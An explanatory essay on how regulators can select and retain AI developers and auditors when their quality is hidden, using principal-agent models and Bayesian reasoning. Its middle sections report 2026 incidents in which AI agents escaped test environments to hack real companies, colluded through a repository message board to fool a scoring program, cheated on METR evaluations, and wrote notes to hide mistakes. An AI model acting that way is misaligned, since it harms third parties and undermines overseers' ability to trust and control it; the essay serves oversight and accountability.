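# Selecting and retaining AI developers and auditors when their quality is hard to observe

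## The problem of choosing agents whose quality cannot be seen

Governments, customers and the public depend on AI developers and on the outside auditors who check their systems, but can rarely see for themselves which of these organisations are competent and honest. Economists and political scientists study the same problem wherever one party delegates a task to another and must judge the work from outside, as voters do with politicians and shareholders with company directors. For AI, it became a practical problem for officials in 2026. In July, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden, describes this duty, which begins in 2028. In September, California passed a law under which a state agency will decide which AI auditors deserve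 official designation. At present, developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Suppose an auditor examines a new model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditor concludes that the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks are adequate, and the developer releases the model. Five months later, a criminal group gets around the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a regional water utility. The auditor's official designation expires that year, and a regulator has to decide whether to renew it.

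If the regulator refuses to keep the auditor, the auditor loses income and standing, and other auditors learn that missing a flaw can do the same to them. Another firm, perhaps a less experienced one, then examines the next model. The decision is therefore both a sanction, which punishes past performance and so gives agents a reason to perform well, and an act of selection, which determines whom the regulator relies on in future. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) contrasts these two purposes in elections, and *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that voters may have to trade one for the other.

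To decide well, the regulator needs to know why the audit failed, but the attack on the utility is consistent with several explanations. The auditor's staff may not have known about the technique the criminals used, or may have known about it but skipped the relevant tests to finish on time. They may have found the weakness and left it out of the report to keep the client. The developer may have withheld information, or altered the model after the audit. Or perhaps nobody knew about the technique at the time, and every auditor in the market would have passed the model. A penalty might discourage an auditor from skipping tests but would do little to correct ignorance, and a new auditor would fare no better than the old one if the developer withheld information.

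### Principals, agents and signals

Fearon calls A accountable to B when there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and B has the power, under formal or informal rules, to reward or sanction A for what A does in that role. The party that delegates (B) is the principal, and the party that acts (A) is the agent. An agent here is a person or an organisation, not the autonomous software that AI companies also call agents.

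An auditor fits the definition fairly well, since it exists to check something on other people's behalf. A developer fits it only in part. It works mainly for its owners and is an agent of the public to the extent that the law makes it one, for instance by requiring it to manage the risk of catastrophic accidents and misuse. The Illinois Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which meets Fearon's second condition.

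A principal cares about an agent's type and effort but can observe neither. Type is a lasting trait, such as skill or honesty. Effort is what the agent chooses to do in a given period, such as how many tests it runs. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a compact version of the standard model. It is written for AI software that competes for jobs, but the algebra holds for any hired party. An agent of type θ picks an action a at a cost of c(θ, a). The output, Z(θ, a), rises with type and effort and also varies by chance. Because the principal sees neither θ nor a, it can tie the payment, p(Z), only to the output. The agent ends up with p(Z) − c(θ, a) and the principal with Z − p(Z).

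In the simplest case, output is the sum of type, effort and luck. An output of 10 could then come from a gifted agent who made little effort (8 + 2 + 0), a mediocre one who worked hard (4 + 6 + 0), or a mediocre one who made little effort but got lucky (4 + 2 + 4). The client sees only the total, so it cannot work out how much each component contributed.

Someone overseeing auditors can observe less than the client in this model, who at least sees what the job was worth. An audit is valuable for the flaws it finds and the harm people avoid as a result, but a report that lists no serious flaws reads the same whether the system had none or the auditor missed them. The overseer has to rely on signals, such as incidents, complaints and audit findings. A signal is anything observable that depends on an agent's type or effort and also on chance. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an agent's reputation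 is the belief about its type that others form from the history of such signals.

### Hidden type and hidden effort

Economists use the term adverse selection for the problem that arises when a principal cannot tell good candidates from poor ones before work begins, and so offers them all the same terms. For example, two AI developers might publish nearly identical safety frameworks, although only one employs people who could recognise a dangerous capability in a model. A hospital that cannot tell which developer is better cannot pay that one more, so the better developer bears the cost of its specialists without being compensated for it.

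The problem is worse among auditors because the profession is so new. Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators yet exist. A consultancy that has never tested a frontier model can therefore describe itself much as an experienced laboratory does, and charge less. If developers then settle on a fee that covers only a cheap audit, the result is adverse selection, because the firms that accept the fee will tend to be those that could not offer a better audit.

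Moral hazard is the problem of hidden effort, and it arises once the agent has the job. To meet a launch date, a developer with an excellent safety team may cut its testing from six weeks to two and still publish the same assurances it would have published after the full six weeks.

A well-documented case from financial auditing is McKesson & Robbins, a company whose president ran a large fraud for years while an independent auditor checked its accounts. *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, recounts the affair. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated in 1939 and concluded that regular inspection of inventories and confirmation of accounts receivable would have exposed the fraud. It faulted the auditor for a lack of vigilance. Because these are ordinary procedures,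 the finding suggests a lack of effort more than a lack of ability. The auditors replied that the man who committed the fraud had also decided the scope of the audit. Even after a full investigation, people disagreed about whether the auditor had been lax or the client had restricted its work.

Outsiders seldom get that much evidence. *Audit Engagement Review* reports that senior auditors' review of their own team's work is critical to a financial audit, but that people outside the firm generally can't see it. The study therefore uses the number of errors in published audit reports as a rough measure of that review.

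A failure that stems from the agent's type is likely to recur whatever the incentives, at least until the agent learns or hires better people, but one that stems from low effort may never recur if the agent has more to lose next time. The regulator in the water-utility case would therefore want to replace the auditor if the failure came from type, but might do better to penalise and keep it if the failure came from effort.

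### Competence and integrity

Type itself has at least two parts. In accounting research the usual starting point is DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list her definition as one of the two most cited: audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In symbols,

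quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

Discovering flaws depends mostly on competence, and reporting them depends mostly on integrity, which here means the willingness to deliver an unwelcome finding. Two hypothetical auditors could each report 45 of every 100 serious flaws, one by discovering 90 and reporting half of them, the other by discovering 50 and reporting 90 per cent of them. A regulator who counts reported flaws would rank the two equal. Yet better training could raise the first auditor's total to at most 50, whereas a reporting rate of 90 per cent would raise it to 81.

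Competence and integrity require different tests. An examiner can test an auditor's competence by planting a flaw in a system and seeing whether the auditor finds it. This reveals little about integrity, because an auditor who knows that the examiner is watching gains nothing by staying silent. Integrity can be observed only when reporting a flaw would hurt the auditor's own interests, as when the report would delay a paying client's product and the auditor believes that nobody else will notice the flaw.

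Lawmakers already treat competence and integrity separately. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers they audit. California's SB 813 (text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) directs the state, when deciding whether to suspend an auditor, to consider conduct that casts doubt on its "integrity, objectivity, or competence." Financial independence is different from integrity, however. An auditor can be honest while depending on one client for most of its income, or dishonest without having any financial ties to developers. Independence rules reduce the temptation to be dishonest, but they don't show whether an auditor would resist it.

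In practice, weak integrity also makes experts less likely to discover flaws. Kalkar and colleagues warn that financial ties and ideological commitments can shape what an expert notices, without any conscious intent. They add that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. As a result, the people best able to find a flaw often have the closest ties to the company that would prefer not to hear about it.

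A developer's competence is its ability to foresee and prevent dangerous behaviour in its models, and its integrity is its willingness to disclose such behaviour and hold back a release because of it.

### The chain of delegation

Several layers of agents stand between the public and an AI model, each answering to the one above. Voters elect a legislature, which sets up a regulator. The regulator may rely on a designation body, which decides which auditors qualify and can withdraw that status. A qualified auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO) in recent US bills, examines the developer. At every step, the principal has a retention rule, stated or unstated, for when to keep or replace its agent, though what "keeping" means varies by step.

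| Principal and agent | What the principal can observe | What it cannot observe | What retention means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and legislature | Statutes, hearings, incidents that reach the news | Whether a quiet year came from good law or good luck | Re-election |
| Legislature and regulator | Annual reports, budgets, enforcement cases | Problems the regulator never looked into | A renewed mandate and budget, reappointment of its head |
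| Regulator and designation body | The list of approved auditors, withdrawals, appeals | How hard the body looked at each applicant | Reappointment of its members, continued authority |
| Designation body and auditor | Qualifications, stated methods, complaints, a sample of past audits | Care taken on audits outside the sample, findings left out of reports | A renewed licence or designation |
| Regulator or customer and developer, through the auditor | Audit reports, incident reports, published safety documents | Whatever the developer withholds from the auditor or changes afterwards | Continued market access, a renewed purchase contract |

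The principals in this table mostly see documents written by their own agents, and those higher up the chain know less. The developer knows how it built and tested the model. The auditor knows only as much of this as the developer lets it see, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers that restricted evaluators' access to details of their models and gave them very little time. Information about how a system behaves in use lies with the organisations that deploy it, and often nobody collects it. Kalkar and colleagues give an example from Michigan, where the state's Auditor General asked the Unemployment Insurance Agency for data on an algorithmic system. The agency was answerable for the system but could not see into it, and depended on an outside developer for such requests. It failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

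The evidence can also go to an office that doesn't make the decision. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General will receive each developer's audit report and will hear of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. They could compare the two and notice an auditor whose clients keep having incidents, but the law gives no authority the power to designate auditors, and developers hire their own. California's agency will be able to suspend or end a designation, but the yearly report each IVO must file under SB 813 covers its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application, not how the audited systems fared afterwards. Developers report incidents to California under a separate law, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to match those reports to the auditor who examined the model.

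Fearon notes that accountability grows more complicated when an agent has several principals, and an AI auditor hired by the developer has at least two. The auditor must satisfy the developer to keep its contract and the designation body to keep its designation. The developer may decide on renewal every year, knowing exactly how agreeable the auditor was, while the designation body decides less often and knows less. When the two want different things, the auditor has reason to favor the developer, which notices more of what it does.

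### The tools at a principal's disposal

A principal in this position can do more than watch for incidents and dismiss whoever was nearest. The tools in use or under discussion are these:

- licences, registers and professional certificates that an agent must hold before it may begin work;
- commitments and contract terms that a good agent can accept at lower cost than a poor one;
- tests on cases whose correct answer the examiner already knows, and second examinations of finished audits;
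- a third party that appoints and pays the auditor in the developer's place;
- penalties that leave the agent in its job, such as fines, an order to repeat an audit at the auditor's own expense, or a pause in new assignments;
- removal, and the choice of a successor.

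## What incidents and clean records reveal

A regulator deciding whether to keep a developer will usually begin with its record: the incidents it has had and the periods in which nothing went wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much a record should change the regulator's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

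The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer is good, divided by its probability if the developer is poor. A ratio above 1 favours the developer, and one below 1 counts against it. If good and poor developers are equally likely to produce the evidence, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't help the regulator tell them apart.

### One incident and nine clean years

Suppose that half of all developers are good, and that good developers have a serious incident in 10 per cent of years and poor ones in 30 per cent. If the regulator knows nothing else about a developer, the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. If the developer then has an incident, the regulator multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.10/0.30, or 1/3. The odds fall to 1 to 3, and the probability that the developer is good falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

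If good developers go a year without an incident 90 per cent of the time and poor developers 70 per cent of the time, one clean year raises the odds that a developer is good from even to 9 to 7, a probability of about 56 per cent. Clean years are weak evidence because poor developers usually have them too.

If the years are independent, the ratios multiply, so n clean years give odds of (9/7)ⁿ. Ninety per cent confidence requires odds of 9 to 1, which takes nine clean years. Eight give about 7.5 to 1, and nine give 9.6 to 1. A developer that has had one incident needs five clean years to get back above 50 per cent.

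This is much slower when harms are rarer. In the table, poor developers are always three times as likely as good ones to have an incident, so a single incident is equally strong evidence of poor quality in every row.

| Yearly chance of an incident (good / poor) | Belief in "good" after one incident | Belief in "good" after one clean year | Clean years needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | 25% | 56% | 9 |
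| 1% / 3% | 25% | 50.5% | 108 |
| 0.1% / 0.3% | 25% | 50.05% | about 1,100 |

The catastrophes that legislators most want to prevent belong in the lower rows, where a clean record provides almost no evidence that a developer is careful.

### What distorts the record

Even a regulator that knew these rates exactly would often misjudge developers because of chance. In the first row, 65 per cent of the good developers would have at least one incident over ten years, and 34 per cent of the poor ones would have none over three years.

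Developers also differ in exposure, meaning how many opportunities they have for something to go wrong. If one company has four incidents in 200,000 risky test runs and another has one in 10,000, the first has more incidents but a fifth of the incident rate. A regulator therefore needs to know how many runs, users or hours of operation each count covers.

The calculation also assumes that a developer's quality stays fixed, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and their staff move between firms. Suppose that each year a developer has a one-in-five chance of changing so much that its quality is in effect redrawn from the same pool, in which half of developers are good. In the first row, the regulator's belief that the developer is good would then never rise above 75 per cent, however long the clean run, because old evidence would lose value as fast as new evidence arrived.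 Successive models from one company can differ a great deal. OpenAI monitored the summaries that its models write for themselves during long tasks and looked for instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, it found such instructions in 2.15 per cent of monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27 per cent of those from its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

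Some incidents have a cause that affects the whole industry, such as a new attack technique or a fault in a tool that everyone uses. If such a cause would lead to an incident at 80 per cent of the good developers exposed to it and 90 per cent of the poor ones, the likelihood ratio is 8/9, and an incident lowers the probability that a developer is good only from 50 to 47 per cent. Four incidents with one common cause are also much weaker evidence than four with separate causes.

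### When honest developers look worse

Regulators mostly see the incidents that developers choose to report. Suppose that, in the first row, good developers report every incident but poor ones report one in six. Poor developers then publish an incident in 5 per cent of years and good ones in 10 per cent. A published incident now has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise the belief that the developer is good from 50 to 67 per cent. A regulator that overlooked the difference in reporting would lower that belief to 25 per cent, and would raise its belief that a poor developer that kept quiet is good to 56 per cent.

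If poor developers reported one incident in three, good and poor developers would publish incidents at the same rate, and the public record would not help a regulator tell them apart. Regulators rarely know these reporting rates, so they may not know whether a published incident suggests that a developer is good or poor.

A developer can also have no incidents to report because it never looked for any. It can truthfully say that it knows of none, and its record is just as clean as that of a developer that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

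### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four leading developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a developer typically asks an AI agent (autonomous software) to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were not supposed to have open internet access.

The first case to become public involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company connected the attack to its models only on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day.

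The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, a model took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. The two victims it had been able to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

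All three had happened in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that runs evaluations for several developers. Irregular then told its other affected clients. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that the news site The Information had published news of the breach earlier that day. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular alerted Google in late July, but Google confirmed the intrusions only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

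| Developer | Systems entered | When it knew | When it told the public | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and some third-party accounts | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, without naming the attacker |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | One company | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | The Information |
| Google | Three companies | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

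From 30 July to 18 September, a ranking of developers by published incidents would have placed Google above Anthropic, although models from both had entered three organisations' systems. Public databases have the same bias. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor includes the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), which records a case that might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not looked for it.

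### Disclosure as evidence of integrity

How a developer discloses an incident can be better evidence of its integrity than the incident itself, provided that a dishonest developer in the same position would have acted differently. OpenAI's prompt admission is fairly weak evidence of integrity because Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A dishonest developer would probably have admitted it too.

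Anthropic was under less pressure to publish, since its victims had noticed nothing. It couldn't count on secrecy, because it had told Irregular and was contacting the victims, but Google stayed silent for seven weeks in much the same position, so keeping quiet was possible. Anthropic's choice to publish is therefore some evidence of candour. Meta's case is hard to interpret, because the press report came about a week after Irregular's warning and nobody outside Meta can tell what it would have done without the report.

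Google's decision not to tell the public counts against its openness, but it wasn't a cover-up. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, and that it argued the public didn't need to know because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised its mistake. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no explicit standards for such disclosures.

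OpenAI published a framework of its own on 16 September, together with six more incidents. It had discovered at least two of them nearly four months earlier, on 25 May, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. It also warns against using the six cases to measure how often such behaviour occurs. The longer list shows that OpenAI now publishes more, but not whether its models misbehave more than those of a company that publishes less.

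### Shared faults and a shared testing partner

The intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google had largely the same cause. Irregular had mistakenly left internet access open, and in some tests the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Irregular told CNN that Meta's breach was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and it confirmed to Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that Google's had the same origin. OpenAI also had an incident with Irregular, which OpenAI described as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

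Being affected by this fault is probably almost no evidence about a developer's quality (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because good and poor developers who used Irregular would have sent their models into the same open environment. The incidents are stronger evidence about Irregular, but a regulator should allow for its larger number of clients. Irregular tests models for most of the leading developers, so a single mistake could cause incidents at four companies, while the same mistake by a rival with one client would have caused only one.

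Irregular was not solely responsible. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access but had not verified this, and it accepts that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs in real time could have exposed the problem. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The other developers evidently did not catch the open connection either. This suggests that usual industry practice was poor, but it gives a regulator no reason to prefer one of these developers to another.

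The models' behaviour once they were online might be more revealing. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on after suspecting that its target was real, and with OpenAI's model, which believed that it was still inside the simulation. However, Anthropic's three models differed from one another just as much. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped on its own. Anthropic cautions that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. The six runs involved were only about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed, and nobody can compare rates without similar totals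 from the other developers.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face bears more directly on the developer, because OpenAI ran those tests itself and, according to its technical report, had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to AI agents using a software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that AI agents had gained administrator control of the repository. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 11 July, its AI agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

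A well-run company would have been more likely than a poorly run one to stop in June, so the missed warnings count against OpenAI (a likelihood ratio below 1). OpenAI also says that the managers responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. This suggests an organisational weakness, which may last longer than one employee's misjudgement. In OpenAI's defence, the AI agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw, different from those the company had just fixed. Outsiders also know about the missed warnings mainly because OpenAI published them. Another developer may have ignored similar alerts but avoided an incident by luck, or disclosed less.

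An independent investigation could in principle settle such questions. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, to examine the incident together with a researcher from Redwood Research. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for ways to fool the test's scoring program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

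These findings are based on about 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators estimate they saw slightly over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. They had to use AI software for much of the reading, and it made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. OpenAI widened their access twice after they pointed out gaps.

OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators did not examine the incidents in May, the company's response or its plans to prevent a repeat. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the AI agents behaved but provides little evidence of whether OpenAI's managers were competent, which a regulator would need to know to decide whether to trust the company again.

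Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. If investigators soften their reports to keep developers cooperative, a regulator has to allow for that as well.

### A test result that depends on the scoring

Outside tests avoid some of the problems of self-reporting, but their results can depend heavily on how the tester scores them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

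METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the confidence interval stretched from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

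If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method but not under the other two, even though its answers were the same. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who needs work done within the rules. A regulator worried about what a model could do while ignoring the rules might reasonably give some credit for successful cheating. The regulator should choose the method before seeing the result and compare developers only on results scored the same way.

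METR was partly reassured by the misconduct it saw. The model's faults were obvious, OpenAI's monitoring had caught others, and the company had shared them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also said it could become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, the drop from 2.15 to 0.27 per cent between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra could mean that the newer model misbehaves less, or that OpenAI's monitor catches less of its misbehaviour.

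### Matching the record to the error

A regulator can err by keeping a poor developer or by dropping a good one. To avoid keeping a poor one, it needs evidence that poor developers seldom manage to produce, and they can often go a year without a published incident. Frequent, minor events are more useful. Suppose good developers mishandle 10 per cent of their security alerts and poor ones 30 per cent. These are the rates from the first example, so nine well-handled alerts in a row justify the same confidence as nine clean years, and a large developer might receive nine alerts in a month. This works only if the alerts are reasonably independent and someone other than the developer picks the sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a similar proposal, in which companies would track all such incidents systematically and independent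 researchers would lead or review the investigation of the worst. Tests with planted defects can produce this kind of evidence on demand, and a pause or cancelled release may add to it if a poor developer would have refused to accept the loss.

A regulator that is more afraid of dropping a good developer than of keeping a poor one should focus on finding out what caused an incident. It should check how many runs the incident count covers, whether competitors had the same fault, and what warnings the developer had. It should reserve its harshest judgement for conduct that good developers almost never engage in, such as hiding an incident from its victims. If 2 per cent of good developers and 20 per cent of poor ones would do that, one proven case lowers the probability that a developer is good from 50 to 9 per cent, far more than an ordinary incident does.

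The regulator in the water-utility case faces the same choice about an auditor. It could find out whether other auditors who examined comparable safeguards had tested for the technique the criminals used. If most had, this auditor's failure to test for it is strong evidence against the auditor. If none had, hiring a different one would probably not have prevented the attack.

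## Why one retention decision cannot easily both select and punish

Even a regulator that learns exactly why an audit failed may be unable to punish the failure and secure a good auditor for the next job with a single decision. Suppose the regulator in the water-utility case discovers that the auditor employs some of the best testers in the market, who knew the criminals' technique but skipped the relevant tests to meet a deadline. If the regulator refuses to renew the auditor's designation, it punishes the carelessness but will probably have to rely on a less skilled firm. If it renews it, it keeps the skilled testers, but other auditors learn that they can skip tests too.

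Economists and political scientists have studied this conflict mainly in elections. Squintani's *Models of Elections* describes elections as simplified contracts, because voters can retain or dismiss a politician but cannot vary the politician's pay with performance. Voters therefore have only one decision with which to both select and punish.

### Punishment when all candidates are alike

The earliest models leave selection out. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that politicians pursue their own interests, and analysed elections as a way for fully informed voters to bring those interests closer to their own. In Ferejohn's (1986) *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, voters see only results, which depend partly on the politician's effort and partly on circumstances. They re-elect the incumbent if results reach a threshold and otherwise choose a challenger. Since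 all politicians in the model are equally able and equally self-interested, voters lose nothing by replacing an incumbent who misses the threshold.

The same threat gives an auditor a reason to work if losing its designation would be costly and effort makes the loss less likely. Let c be the cost of working hard and V the value of keeping the designation. Let d₀ be the probability of dismissal if the auditor is slack and d₁ the probability if it is diligent. A diligent auditor can expect (1 − d₁)V − c, and a slack one (1 − d₀)V. The auditor therefore works hard if

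(d₀ − d₁) × V ≥ c.

The threat of dismissal motivates effort only if the effort costs no more than the resulting fall in the risk of dismissal times the value of staying. Suppose that thorough testing costs an auditor an extra $300,000 and that its designation is worth $2 million in future profit. If thorough testing cuts the risk of dismissal from 30 to 10 per cent, it is worth $400,000 to the auditor, so the auditor will do it. If results depend more on luck and the risk falls only from 30 to 20 per cent, thorough testing is worth $200,000, so the auditor will skip it.

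The regulator affects how much the risk falls by choosing the threshold. Suppose diligent auditors score 1 on average, slack auditors score 0 on average, and luck shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1.

| Minimum score for renewal | Risk of dismissal if slack | Risk of dismissal if diligent | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6 points |
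| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6 points |

Auditors have little reason to work hard if the regulator dismisses nearly all of them or nearly none of them. Effort most improves an auditor's chance of being retained when the score required for retention is halfway between the typical score of a diligent auditor and that of a slack one.

A demanding target can also reduce average output when the difficulty of the work varies. In the version of the model in Acemoglu's *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2017), the politician meets the target only in periods when the discounted value of staying in office justifies the effort. Voters therefore face a tradeoff between setting a higher target and having politicians meet it more often. An auditor that must run 100 tests per model might do so on nine jobs out of ten and run none on the tenth, for an average of 90. If the target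 were 150, it might meet it on only half of its jobs and run none on the rest, for an average of 75.

Ferejohn concluded that voters should hold politicians to the same target in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his analysis. Voters do better with targets that become more lenient over time, because the prospect of easier targets later makes the job more valuable to keep, so politicians work harder early on. But this only works if voters keep their word. Once the targets become lenient, voters would get more from a newcomer held to strict ones.

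### Fearon's argument

Fearon asked what happens to the threat of dismissal when candidates differ in type. The principal decides whether to keep the agent after the work is done, so the decision affects only who does the next job. A forward-looking principal therefore uses past performance only as evidence about future performance, and keeps the incumbent if it expects a replacement to do worse.

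When all candidates are alike, the principal has no preference between the incumbent and a newcomer, so it can choose whatever retention threshold best motivates agents. It loses this freedom when candidates differ in quality, because dismissing an incumbent who looks better than a newcomer would leave it worse off. Agents can foresee that the principal will not want to do this, so they have little reason to fear the threat of dismissal.

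Suppose half of all auditors are skilled, and an auditor's average score depends on skill as well as effort. Luck affects scores as much as before.

| | Slack | Diligent |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled auditor | 6 | 7 |
| Unskilled auditor | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that wanted to make skilled auditors diligent would announce a minimum score of 6.5. Diligence would then cut a skilled auditor's risk of dismissal from 69 to 31 per cent. With the costs above, that reduction is worth about $770,000 to the auditor, well over the $300,000 it would spend on being diligent.

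Suppose that an auditor scores 6.2. Unskilled auditors almost never score so high, so the regulator can be practically certain that this one is skilled, whereas a replacement would be skilled only half the time. The regulator will therefore want to keep the auditor, whatever it announced. Ashworth and colleagues show that the principal's best threshold is the midpoint between the expected results of skilled and unskilled agents, provided that the incumbent and the replacement are equally likely to be skilled beforehand and luck is symmetric. If auditors are diligent, that midpoint is 4. A skilled auditor that slacks would fall below 4 only 2.3 per cent of the time, and diligence would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. That reduction is worth about $43,000 to the auditor, which is too little to justify the extra work. A regulator that expects slack work will lower the threshold to 3, which weakens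 the incentive further.

Agents still have some incentive to work, because poor results make them look less able. But the principal can no longer make that incentive as strong as it would like. The threat of dismissal is fully credible only when an agent that deserves punishment also looks like a worse choice for the future, as an auditor with a score of 1 does. Selection and punishment conflict when a skilled auditor was careless or an unskilled one did its best. Dismissing the unskilled auditor makes sense as selection, but it punishes the auditor despite its effort.

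### When the bad trait is a willingness to shirk

Some readers have taken Fearon to show that elections cannot both select and punish. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) replies that the two purposes are fully consistent if politicians differ in whether they need an outside incentive to work. It cites *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Repeated Elections Model* (Banks and Sundaram, 1993), which combines hidden type and hidden effort in one model.

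Suppose that half of all auditors are conscientious and always work thoroughly, while the other half are opportunists who do so only when it benefits them. A thorough audit succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 60 per cent. If opportunists are careless, a failed audit lowers the probability that the auditor is conscientious from 50 to 20 per cent. A replacement has a 50 per cent chance of being conscientious, so the regulator wants to dismiss the auditor to improve the next audit. The dismissal also carries out the regulator's threat to punish failure. Opportunists know this, and working thoroughly would cut their risk of dismissal from 40 to 10 per cent.

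If this leads every opportunist to do thorough work, the two types behave alike, which economists call pooling. Audits then fail only by chance, so failures give the regulator no evidence about type. The regulator can still dismiss auditors that fail, since it loses nothing by doing so, but as in Ferejohn's model, dismissal then motivates auditors without improving the pool of auditors. If thorough work is too costly for some opportunists, they remain careless, and failures still provide some evidence about type.

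*Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy* (Duggan and Martinelli, 2019) examines how elections change as office becomes more valuable. Politicians in the model know their own type and differ in the policies they would choose if left alone. Some below-average politicians may choose between "taking it easy" by staying close to the policies they prefer and "going for broke" by imitating better types. As the rewards of office grow, voters raise their standard, and the better politicians do more to meet it. Under some additional assumptions, even the worst type eventually imitates the best and the probability of re-election approaches one for everybody, so elections act as a sanction but hardly select at all.

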